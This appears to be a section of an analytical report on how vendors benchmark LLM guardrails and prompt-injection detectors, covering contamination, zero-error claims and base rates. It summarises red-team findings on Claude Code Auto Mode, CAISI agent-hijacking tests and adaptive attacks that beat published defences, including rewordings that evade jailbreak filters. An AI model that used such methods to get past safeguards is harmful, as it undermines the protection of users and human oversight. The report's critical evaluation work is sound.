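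The relabelling raised every product's catch rate. By the original labels, all 1,018 items were attacks, and DKnownAI Guard flagged 838 (82.3%), Lakera 833, AWS 760 and Azure 739. The ranking is the same, so DKnownAI Guard's first place doesn't depend on the relabelling, but its lead over Lakera halves to five items. The reviewers may well have been right, since public datasets contain mislabelled items and all four products let through most of the 166 relabelled items. However, Li and colleagues don't report how many reviewers there were, how often they agreed, or whether they had seen any product's results. The reviewers also came from the company that makes DKnownAI Guard, so they may have used the same definition of a threat that the product was built on.

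Finally, the authors decided what counted as a block for each product:

- For Azure, they counted a detected attack or any harmful category with a severity above zero, which is the most sensitive rule possible.
- For Lakera, they counted only detections in the two highest confidence bands.
- For AWS, they counted any content filter that fired.
- For DKnownAI Guard, they counted all three of its alarm statuses.

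None of these rules is unreasonable, and the one for Lakera fits that company's advice against judging its product by the strictest policy. But the published ranking holds for one combination of settings, which a competitor picked. A less demanding rule for Lakera could only have raised its catch rate, though with more false alarms, and ten more catches would have tied it for first place. A stricter rule for Azure could only have reduced its 24 false alarms, though it would also have lost some catches.

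### Who came first in the vendors' own comparisons

At least three more vendors have published comparisons that include their own product. Fiddler's *Enterprise Guardrails Benchmarks Analysis* (2025) covers jailbreaks, toxicity and faithfulness (whether an answer sticks to its source material). Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026) reports results for the detector that Goehausen and Sousa tested. Lakera's *PINT Benchmark* ranks prompt-injection detectors by a single score.

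| Tester | Result for its own product | Main rivals | Where a rival did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | First on both measures | AWS, Azure, Lakera | Nowhere |
| GuardionAI | First on F1 | AWS, Azure, Google | All three had fewer false positives |
| NeuralTrust | First on jailbreaks and toxicity | AWS, Azure | Both had fewer false positives |
| Johnston, for Alice | First on F1 and precision | AWS, Azure, three open models | Deepset caught more; Azure had fewer false positives |
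| Fiddler | First on all three tasks | AWS, Azure, OpenAI | Nowhere |
| Constellation Network | First on 8 of 16 benchmarks | Lakera and others, from published scores | Second on three benchmarks, third on one |
| Lakera | First, with 98.1% | AWS (92.8%), Azure, Meta, ProtectAI | Only one score published |

All seven vendors came first in their own test. The AI Guardrails Index would be an eighth case, because its publisher ranks first in most of its categories.

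This doesn't prove that any of the tests was unfair. Suppose 30 equally good vendors each ran a fair test against three rivals, and only the winners published. Seven or eight would publish, all with first-place results. Vendors that lost have little reason to tell anyone, so there is no way to count them. A vendor might also lose one test, improve its product and publish the next. Medicine has a similar problem with sponsorship bias, the tendency of company-funded studies to favour the company's product.

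Whichever explanation is right, a buyer learns very little from a vendor's first place in its own test, because the buyer would have seen a first place anyway. The details can still be useful. In Fiddler's test, AWS had an F1 of 0.92 on jailbreaks, close behind Fiddler's own 0.94, while GuardionAI puts AWS's F1 at 0.108. Fiddler had a reason to make AWS look bad, so the 0.92 is more believable than a similar figure from AWS would be.

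Fiddler's narrow win is less convincing. Fiddler compares each product's best F1, and its own product gives a continuous score, so it could choose the best of many thresholds, while AWS and Azure offered only low, medium and high.

Readers can't use the table to rank the specialist firms against each other either. Six of the seven vendors measured themselves against Amazon and Microsoft. Lakera is the only one of the seven whose product appears in another vendor's test.

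### When the product has seen the test before

A vendor that builds both a guardrail and its test may use the same material for both. This overlap between training and test data is called contamination. In the simplest case, the same prompt appears in both. More often, the test contains a close variant of a training prompt, or another prompt from the same source.

In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) measured how much the choice of test cases changes a classifier's score. Akhi generated 5,441 prompts from templates and trained the same kind of classifier in two ways. In the first, Akhi set aside a random tenth of the training prompts for testing, and the classifier got 100% of them right. But 70.1% of those test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. In the second, Akhi kept three types of attack out of the training data, and accuracy fell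 to 75.5%. Labeling every prompt an attack would have scored 66.0% on that test. Adding 24 examples of two of the missing types to the training data raised accuracy on the part of the test that covered them from 66.7% to 96.5%. A vendor whose test covers only the attack types in its training data can therefore report a nearly perfect score that doesn't measure performance on other types.

Real datasets cause a subtler problem. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, combined 18 public datasets in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026). Six contained only attacks and five only harmless text, such as office emails. A classifier can do well on such a collection by learning to recognize each dataset, because in those eleven every prompt has the same label. Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

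To measure the effect, Fomin trained detectors on all the datasets but one, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset (leave-one-dataset-out testing). The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.996 in an ordinary test to 0.912. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. Fomin tested simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, not commercial guardrails, so the size of the drop may not carry over, but guardrail vendors train on many of the same public datasets.

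NeuralTrust discloses that its best figure comes from the easier kind of test. It reports that its detector for indirect injections, which arrive in documents and web pages, catches 99.8% of them, measured on a held-out part of the detector's own training data. Two sources supplied 94% of the attacks, and the detector caught essentially all of those. It caught 81.1% of the 53 attacks hidden in pages that a browsing agent reads. The second figure is more relevant to a customer with a browsing agent, though it rests on few cases.

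Lakera promises that its product "is not - and will never be - directly trained" on the 3,007 inputs in PINT. That promise doesn't exclude training on similar inputs, and Lakera says some of PINT's inputs come from its own database of attacks. If the product was trained on other entries in that database, it has had relevant training that rival products haven't.

A vendor can fit its product to a test without training on it. NeuralTrust releases a retrained model only if it beats the previous one on a benchmark, which is sensible quality control. But if the vendor publishes scores from that same benchmark, each new version has been selected for doing well on it, and the score will gradually overstate performance elsewhere.

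### How to detect contamination

The direct method is to search for duplicates and near-duplicates. Constellation Network compares prompts by Jaccard similarity, the number of text fragments two prompts share divided by the number of distinct fragments in the two combined. If two prompts have ten fragments each and share nine, their similarity is 9/11, or 0.82. Constellation groups prompts with a similarity of 0.8 or more and, in a second run of its test, keeps each group entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. If the score drops in the second run, near-duplicates were inflating the first score.

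Only someone with the training data can do this, and vendors rarely publish theirs. Outsiders can instead write new prompts and compare the product's results on them with its results on well-known ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) makes this comparison for ten guardrail models that anyone can download, using 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 new ones.

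| Model | Accuracy on published prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B (Meta) | 51.1% | 24.8% |

The best model on the published prompts came only fifth on the new ones, among the nine models for which Young gives both figures.

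Part of the drop in accuracy comes from a change in the mix of prompts. More than a third of the published prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B passes nearly all harmless prompts and misses most attacks, so its accuracy falls as the share of attacks rises. Based on its overall rates on each kind of prompt, the change in mix alone would lower its accuracy by about 24 points, out of the 26 it lost.

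Qwen3Guard does about as well on harmless prompts as on attacks. Young's totals imply that it caught about 90% of the published attacks and 29% to 36% of the new ones.

Contamination could explain the 57-point drop, but so could harder prompts. Young wrote the new prompts in styles expected to succeed, and concedes that the study can't prove contamination. There were few new prompts, but the resulting margin of error, about 8 points, is much smaller than the drop. To separate the two explanations, a tester would need new prompts written the same way as the published ones, so that only their novelty differed. The cause matters less to a buyer than the fact that Qwen3Guard's 91.0% was a bad guide to how it would handle unfamiliar attacks, since real attackers don't restrict themselves to published prompts.

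### Practices that make a vendor's test more credible

The easiest remedy is to mark where the test data overlaps with a guardrail's training data. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four guardrail models on public benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks overlap with the training data of the guardrails that share their names, and the paper reports those results separately. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail, a software library that runs different guardrails through one interface, attaches a contamination flag to each score. In its documentation, *Benchmarks & Model Cards* gives the example of a 0.91 score for Deepset's detector on a dataset that Deepset trained it on. The library also compares two scores only if they share the same version of the dataset, labels, measure, threshold policy and testing software. Hardly any of the figures for AWS and Azure at the start of this section would meet that requirement.

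Leave-one-dataset-out testing takes more work, but it estimates how far a score depends on familiar sources. Constellation Network reports that Gate AI's F1 fell from 97.4% to 94.6% when it retrained the detector's final stage leaving out each dataset in turn. The drop is modest, which counts in the product's favour. As Constellation acknowledges, the test can't rule out all contamination, because many of the datasets are older than the language models underneath today's detectors, so the models' original training may have included them.

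The fairest way to compare products is at a matched false positive rate. The tester adjusts one product's threshold until it wrongly flags the same share of harmless items as its rival, then compares catch rates. NeuralTrust claimed to do this but published rates that didn't match. For each dataset where outside researchers had published a false positive rate for Lakera, Constellation adjusted Gate AI to match it. Constellation reports that Gate AI then did at least as well as Lakera on every dataset that allowed a direct comparison.

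Gate AI still had an advantage in the main test because its final stage had trained on other prompts from the same datasets, and there is no evidence that Lakera's product had. The fall from 97.4% to 94.6% suggests that this familiarity added about three points, which could decide a close comparison.

### The vendors' reply

Vendors can argue that they are the right people to design these tests. They see attacks on their customers every day, while public datasets become outdated. The largest set of attacks in Young's study, for instance, dates from 2022 and 2023. Vendors also know how their products should be set up, and an outsider who doesn't may get meaningless results.

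Good evidence supports the argument about settings. Wavestone tested every product in its default configuration. NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI flagged every prompt as malicious, while LLM Guard flagged none. These results mostly reflect the lack of configuration. According to Constellation Network, a competitor, Lakera's lowest advertised false positive rates depend on calibration for each customer. If so, a test without that calibration would understate the performance a paying customer gets, but the advertised rate would also give a new customer little information about the product before calibration.

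But if vendors know their own products best, Amazon should choose the settings for its product. The argument that supports a vendor's figures for its own product therefore undermines its figures for rivals' products. A vendor could ask each rival for a recommended setting before the test, or publish results at every setting the rival offers, as NeuralTrust did for AWS. The second option takes only computing time and doesn't require anyone's cooperation.

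The argument that vendors know the threats better is weaker. A vendor that sees real attacks can write a more realistic test than an academic with old datasets. However, it also trains its product on those attacks, so its test will best cover what the product handles best and will omit whatever the vendor hasn't noticed. Buyers who test on attacks supplied by the vendor will miss the same things. The sample files that the antivirus company Cylance gave to prospective customers raised this problem. A vendor's knowledge is most useful when the vendor publishes results for each type and source of attack, so that buyers can find the types they expect to face and see which ones are missing.

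## What does a result of zero errors prove?

Some vendors report zero false positives or zero successful attacks. Either claim can be true of the test, but it only puts an upper limit on how often the product will fail in use. That limit depends on how many separate cases the tester tried, and it holds only for cases like those in the test.

### The rule of three

If a guardrail wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless items, a randomly drawn harmless item passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* items drawn independently all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A guardrail that wrongly flags 1% of harmless items therefore has a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 of them, so zero errors on 100 items is weak evidence that the rate is below 1%.

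To find the 95% upper bound, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

According to the statistical rule of three, a test of *n* items would produce zero errors less than 5% of the time if the true error rate were above 3/*n*.

| Harmless items tested, none flagged | 95% upper bound on the false positive rate | Wrong blocks a day at that rate, with a million harmless requests |
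|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 166 | 1.8% | 18,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

For 10 items, the table uses the exact formula because 3/*n* is a little too high when *n* is small. The second row uses the number of harmless items in Li and colleagues' comparison of four guardrails. The bounds are upper limits rather than estimates, so the real rate may be far lower.

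A few errors in a large test can be better evidence than none in a small one. With one error, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3. Two false alarms in 10,000 items therefore put the upper bound on the false alarm rate at 0.06%, while none in 100 items puts it at 3%.

A rate reported as 0.0% may have been rounded down from a few errors. NeuralTrust reported a false positive rate of 0.0% for Amazon's guardrail on 10,800 harmless prompts, which could mean anything from zero to five errors. The upper bound on the true rate is about 0.03% with zero errors and 0.1% with five, so a buyer needs the error count as well as the percentage.

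The rule also shows how large a test a claim needs. Lakera's claim of "<0.5% False Positives" would need a test of about 600 harmless items with no errors, and a claim of less than 0.01% would need 30,000. Even then, when many vendors run tests, some may see no errors by luck. If 20 guardrails each had a true false positive rate of 0.3% and each faced 1,000 harmless items, at least one would probably show no errors, and its vendor could advertise a perfect score even though its guardrail was no better than the others.

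The same arithmetic applies to attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 model in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%. The article also mentions a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which 2.0% of attacks on the same model succeeded within 15 attempts. That rate is low, but it doesn't fit well with the headline's suggestion that the problem may be solved.

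### Why ten runs of one attack aren't ten trials

The rule of three applies only to independent trials, and repeated runs of the same test item usually aren't independent. A test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how much this matters. In the agent's Auto Mode, the user doesn't have to approve each action because a classifier checks them all and blocks those that look dangerous. Other detectors scan incoming web pages and files for hidden instructions.

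Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5. Two other Claude models had the same result. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, by the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026), cites an Anthropic chart that gives the success rate as 0.00%. The two decimal places suggest more precision than the test had, since a single success would have raised the rate to 0.14%.

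If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound would be about 0.4%. But if the model recognises an instruction hidden in a web page as a trick in one run, it will probably do so in the other nine runs of that scenario too. In the extreme case, where all ten runs of a scenario always end the same way, the test contains only 72 independent trials and the bound rises to about 4%.

Statisticians handle the cases in between with a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones and 1 if they always agree. With *m* runs per scenario, *n* runs are worth roughly this many independent ones:

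*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)·*ρ*)

| Correlation between runs of one scenario | Equivalent number of independent runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.2% |

Nobody can estimate *ρ* from 720 identical results. But Trajectory Labs also ran the scenarios against GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in a comparable mode of OpenAI's Codex agent, and 42 of those runs (5.83%) succeeded. The successes could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42. A breakdown by scenario would show how strongly the runs were correlated for that model, which would give some idea of the right bound for Claude.

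Another test suggests that the correlation can be strong. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to hijack an agent running on an older Claude model. Attacks for five malicious tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt. With 25 attempts at each attack, an average of only 80% succeeded at least once. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance, practically all the attacks would have worked at least once in 25 attempts, but about a fifth never did.

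Even 4% isn't a firm upper limit on the error rate in the Auto Mode test, because the 72 scenarios may resemble one another. If one team wrote them all using a dozen techniques, the number of independent trials could be closer to 12. Adding the results for the other two Claude models doesn't help much, because they faced the same scenarios.

### What the Auto Mode test does establish

The test has two strengths. Anthropic says it never saw the scenarios beforehand. The successes against GPT-5.6 Sol also show that at least some of the attacks worked and that the tester could detect a success, which a result of zero errors alone can't show.

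But the test provides little evidence about Auto Mode itself. Anthropic reports that with Auto Mode off and no other safeguards added, attacks on its latest models succeeded in 0.09% of runs on average. If that average covers the same three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 2,160 runs, so Auto Mode had almost nothing to stop. A fall from two successes to none could easily be chance. The test is much better evidence for OpenAI's guardrail, which cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 137 in 720 runs to 42.

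Auto Mode made errors in other, more demanding tests in Anthropic's article. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Auto Mode missed 7% of the attacks after Anthropic had improved it. Anthropic warns that these attacks were deliberately extreme and that the 7% doesn't apply to real traffic. These figures are consistent with the zero result, because a prompt injection succeeds only if the model follows the hidden instruction and the guardrail lets the resulting action through. In the Trajectory Labs test, the models nearly always refused to follow the instruction.

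Anthropic gives no false positive rate for Auto Mode in this article. It says about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure doesn't distinguish correct blocks from false alarms, so it can't support the claim that Auto Mode doesn't slow legitimate tasks.

Anthropic paid for the evaluation it calls "independent". The tester, Trajectory Labs, describes itself in a job advertisement, *AI Red Teamer*, as a startup "working with leading AI companies", so its clients come from the industry it tests. Trajectory Labs doesn't appear to have published its own report, which leaves outsiders with only Anthropic's summary.

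Anthropic says in its article that Auto Mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes themselves. One of its staff was less careful, saying shortly before the results came out that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Simon Willison, a software developer, thinks Auto Mode is better than asking people to approve every action, but he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection result.

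### Other ways to reach zero

A test with few harmless samples can easily produce zero false positives. *CodeIPI*, the UK AI Security Institute's test of coding agents, reports "Zero false positives across all models and all runs", but it contains only ten harmless samples. Running more models on those ten shows whether the models agree about them, but doesn't show how any model would handle other harmless samples. The 95% upper bound on each model's false positive rate is about 26%.

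The harmless items may also be too easy. *BrowseSafe* (2025), a paper on prompt injection in web browsing, criticises existing benchmarks for often lacking difficult harmless samples, such as web pages full of distracting elements. If a guardrail flags none of 10,000 greetings and weather questions, the test puts a tight statistical bound on its false positive rate, but only for inputs like these. A law firm whose staff paste in contracts full of commands ("the tenant must disregard all previous notices") would learn little from that result.

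A high threshold can produce a zero from any items, so a vendor should always give the catch rate at the same threshold.

Finally, a vendor can define false positives narrowly or explain them away. It might count only blocked messages, not those that received a warning, or only the errors that customers reported. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) reports a precision of 1.00, meaning no false alarms, and gives enough detail to see what that figure covers. The paper tests a scanner, which attacks AI applications and reports their weaknesses. Precision is calculated the same way for a scanner as for a guardrail.

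Maiorano built four small stand-in applications with different defences and chose five categories from a list of major AI risks that the security community OWASP maintains. Pairing each application with each category gave 20 combinations. Before the first run, he finalised the attacks and recorded which combinations should produce a finding.

| | Scanner reported a weakness | Scanner reported nothing |
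|---|---|---|
| Maiorano expected a weakness | 9 | 3 |
| Maiorano expected none | 0 | 8 |

Fixing the expectations in advance prevents a researcher from adjusting them to fit the results, and few guardrail vendors say they do this. But the precision of 1.00 comes from only nine findings. Even if the nine were independent, the true precision could be as low as 72%. The false positive rate could be as high as 31%, because the test found no errors in only eight cases. Precision would also fall if real problems were less common than in this test, where they made up 12 of the 20 cases.

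Maiorano ran everything ten times and got identical results. He calculated his 95% confidence intervals by resampling the ten runs, and resampling identical numbers always gives the same number, so the intervals had no width. He says the identical results reflect the artificial applications and wouldn't hold for real systems. A reader who saw only "1.00, ten replications" could easily mistake it for strong evidence.

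The figure also leaves out most of the scanner. Maiorano had added four new components to 21 older ones, and only findings in the five risk categories count towards the precision. On the best-defended application, the older components produced 37 findings. Most came from a detector that misclassified the application's refusal message as a successful attack, which the paper describes as "a false-positive class out of scope". Excluding these findings is reasonable in a study of the new components, but anyone using the whole scanner would have to deal with the false alarms.

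Maiorano argues that the three misses aren't errors either. One application limited requests per second, which stopped the attacks before they could succeed, so the scanner had nothing to report. This explanation is plausible, but he still counts them as misses and reports a recall of 0.75. A vendor could use a similar explanation to remove errors from its count, which would inflate its score in the same way as relabelling only the disputed items.

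The rate limit also produced a false success in an early version of another Maiorano experiment. Two applications appeared to block at least 98% of attacks, but they were rejecting nearly every request because the test was sending requests too quickly. When he slowed the test down, one application blocked none of the attacks and the other blocked 10%. A tester can catch this mistake by sending harmless requests at the same speed and checking that they get through.

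### Why no bound covers an attacker who adapts

The rule of three assumes that future cases will come from the same source as the test cases. This can be nearly true for false positives if the tester draws harmless items at random from a company's traffic. Next month's traffic will probably be similar, and customers who ask about late deliveries aren't trying to set off the filter.

But attackers look for the cases a guardrail misses. Suppose a guardrail misses one in every 1,000 possible attacks. A tester who draws 720 at random has a 49% chance of seeing none succeed. An attacker who keeps trying will need about 1,000 attempts on average to find one that works, and can then reuse it. The guardrail will miss that attack every time until the vendor fixes it, even though the miss rate across all possible attacks is still 0.1%. A bigger fixed test would put a tighter bound on the overall rate,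 but it wouldn't stop an attacker from finding and reusing an attack that works.

CAISI measured the effect of adapting the attacks. The Claude model it tested resisted known attacks much better than the previous version, and the strongest known attack succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks and keeping the others for testing. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, adapted their attacks to 12 published defences. They reached success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of the defences.

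A filter that makes no errors in one test can miss most attacks in a larger one, and rewording the attacks can make it miss even more. One of Maiorano's applications had a filter for known jailbreak phrases, which blocked all six jailbreaks in his original test but only four of 20 in a broader set. When a language model reworded each of those 20 in five ways, the filter blocked five of the 100 new versions. Maiorano writes that he was tempted to score his best-defended application as "perfectly defended" but decided against it.

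The attacks in the Auto Mode test didn't adapt to Auto Mode. Anthropic says they were optimised against Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results. They are therefore new to every model in the comparison, which is fair to OpenAI but may also make them weak. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people attacked 13 models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones, but not the other way around. If the newer Claude models are more robust than Opus 4.7, which seems likely, attacks tuned on Opus 4.7 would mostly fail against them even if better attacks existed.

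Less than three weeks after Anthropic published its result, wunderwuzzi reported that most of a small number of attempts against Opus 5 in Auto Mode had succeeded. Crosley points out in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the researcher presented these as small samples, not as a general success rate. Both results can be correct, because the average over 72 fixed scenarios can be close to zero while an attack outside that set works more often than not.

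*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed. If a vendor considers an outcome intended, it has no reason to count it as a failure, so a claim of zero successful attacks also needs to define a successful attack. In the Trajectory Labs test, an attack succeeded if it would have led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data.

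A result of zero errors in one use of a model may not hold for another. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the success rate by the 200th attempt to 57.1%.

### What a "none observed" claim should say

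A vendor with a clean result can report it honestly in a few sentences. For false positives, it might write:

> At a threshold of 0.85, version 4.2 flagged none of 3,000 harmless messages. We drew the messages at random from one customer's October 2026 traffic, one per conversation. The 95% upper bound on the false positive rate for that traffic is 0.1%. At the same threshold, the product caught 88% of the attacks in our test.

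Taking one message per conversation matters because messages from the same conversation tend to resemble each other, as repeated runs do.

For attacks, the Auto Mode result could read:

In a July 2026 test that we paid for, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against Opus 5 in Auto Mode and observed no successful attacks. For scenarios of the same kind, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is between 0.4% and about 4%, depending on how similar the repeated runs were. The attacks were tuned on an older model, and the test did not include attackers who could adapt to Auto Mode.

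Anthropic disclosed most of these facts, but its article doesn't give the upper bound or state plainly that nobody in this test adapted the attacks to Auto Mode.

A vendor that invites people to attack its product should report how many took part, how long they had, what they knew about the guardrail and whether they could see its verdicts. "Twenty experienced testers with a week each found no working attack" gives a buyer an idea of how much effort a break-in would take, which is more useful than a percentage for judging the risk from a determined attacker. Such a result is hard to achieve. In the contest that CAISI describes, participants made more than 250,000 attempts and broke all 13 models at least once.

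Vendors also have a legal reason to say "none observed" rather than "zero," because a claim of "zero bias" for another kind of AI product has led to legal action.

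## What does a catch rate mean when attacks are rare?

In the comparison by Li and colleagues, DKnownAI Guard caught 96.5% of attacks and wrongly flagged 9.6% of harmless items. Attacks made up 84% of that test. They probably make up a much smaller share of what most companies receive, and in that case most of the guardrail's alarms can be false even if both rates stay the same.

### The same guardrail in a test and in live traffic

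DKnownAI Guard raised 838 alarms in the test, 822 for attacks and 16 for harmless items, so 98% of its alarms were right. Now suppose a company receives a million requests and one in 1,000 is an attack:

| | Attacks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 965 | 95,904 |
| Passed | 35 | 903,096 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |

The guardrail now raises nearly 97,000 alarms, and only 1% of them are correct. Even a perfect catch rate, with all 1,000 attacks caught, would increase that share only from 1.00% to 1.03%, because nearly all the alarms come from harmless requests.

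The share of alarms that are right is the positive predictive value. Let *s* be the catch rate, *f* the false positive rate and *r* the base rate, the share of all traffic that is attacks. Bayes' rule gives:

positive predictive value = *r·s* ÷ (*r·s* + (1 − *r*)·*f*)

The same rule is easier to use with odds:

odds that an alarm is right = *r* ÷ (1 − *r*) × *s* ÷ *f*

The first fraction depends only on the traffic, and the second depends only on the guardrail's two rates. Here *s* ÷ *f* is about 10, so an alarm raises the odds of an attack from 1:999 to about 10:999.

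The 9.6% false positive rate is almost certainly too high for ordinary traffic, because the harmless items in that test were unusually hard to classify. At a rate of 0.1%, the same million requests would produce 999 false alarms and 965 true ones, so about half the alarms would be right.

| Base rate | Alarms that are right, at 9.6% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% (the test) | 98% | 99.8% | 99.98% |
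| 10% | 53% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

This calculation can change which product looks better. In NeuralTrust's test, its own detector caught 92.0% of jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 2.3%, while Amazon's caught 74.1% with a rate of 0.0%. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, about 4% of NeuralTrust's alarms would be real attacks, compared with at least 60% of Amazon's, even if the 0.0% were rounded down from five errors. NeuralTrust's product would still catch more attacks, but a company whose staff review every alarm might well prefer Amazon's.

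The share of alarms that are correct also depends on the mix of harmless items. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested a detector that wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary agent sessions and 38.7% of harmless sessions designed to look suspicious. With attacks making up 2% of sessions, 11.7% of its alarms would be correct if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if they were all designed to look suspicious.

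A guardrail also has many chances to raise a false alarm when it monitors an agent. If it scans 50 tool responses during one task, and each harmless response has an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, it will interrupt about 5% of harmless tasks. A buyer should therefore ask whether a vendor's false positive rate is per message, per conversation or per task.

### Why accuracy and F1 hide this

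If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a guardrail that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate but stops no attacks. A guardrail with DKnownAI Guard's rates is 90.4% accurate, even though it stops 965 of every 1,000 attacks.

Accuracy can also hide a fall in the catch rate. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) tested a detector of malicious Android apps on two datasets, each with ten harmless apps for every malicious one. Its catch rate was 96.4% on one and 84.6% on the other, but its accuracy differed by only 1.4 percentage points.

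F1 depends on the base rate, but a published F1 uses the base rate of the test. Li and colleagues' counts give DKnownAI Guard an F1 of 97%. With the same catch rate and false positive rate, its F1 would be 2% at one attack per 1,000 requests. In a similar example from *PIDS-Bench*, a prompt-injection detector had an F1 above 0.98 in the test, but only 7.0% of its alarms would be correct if there were 999 harmless inputs for every attack.

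The area under the ROC curve stays the same however rare attacks become, so it can look good even when most alarms are false. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested has an area of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate, with the benchmark's own mix of harmless sessions, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every true one.

### Axelsson's argument and what came after

This problem arose in computer security long before language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied Bayes' rule to systems that watch computers for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is.

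Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. He concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system's usefulness more than the catch rate does.

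In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson cited studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people would lose faith in a device long before half its alarms were false. Nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection, so he was arguing by analogy. He also acknowledged in 1999 that he had assumed his intrusion frequencies and that later work would have to measure them.

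Later researchers knew the argument but didn't always apply it. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on machine learning from leading security conferences and found the base-rate fallacy fully present in 10% of them. That figure may understate the problem, because the reviewers gave papers the benefit of the doubt, and more than half the papers relied at least partly on unsuitable performance measures, which can hide the same problem from readers. The reviewers also contacted 135 of the papers' authors. Of the 49 who replied, 77% agreed that the fallacy is frequent in security research, though those who replied may have been the ones most concerned about such mistakes.

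Tests of agent monitors still rarely account for low base rates. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the items in mixed test sets. Axelsson had remarked that an office where intrusions reached 30% of activity would have a serious problem. None of the eleven evaluations varied the share of anomalies.

### How common are attacks in practice?

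Few measurements of how common attacks are have been published, and a company's own alarm count doesn't show this, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed attacks. Anthropic's reports on its jailbreak classifiers put limits on some of the numbers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version refused about 19 more conversations (0.38%) in a random sample of 5,000 from the company's public chatbot. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

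A 0.05% flag rate means 500 flags per million exchanges, including both real attacks and false alarms. The false positive rate therefore can't be much above 0.05%, and the system can't be catching more than 500 attacks per million exchanges. If it catches 90% of attacks, at most about one in 1,800 exchanges is an attack, but if it catches only half, the base rate could be as high as one in 1,000.

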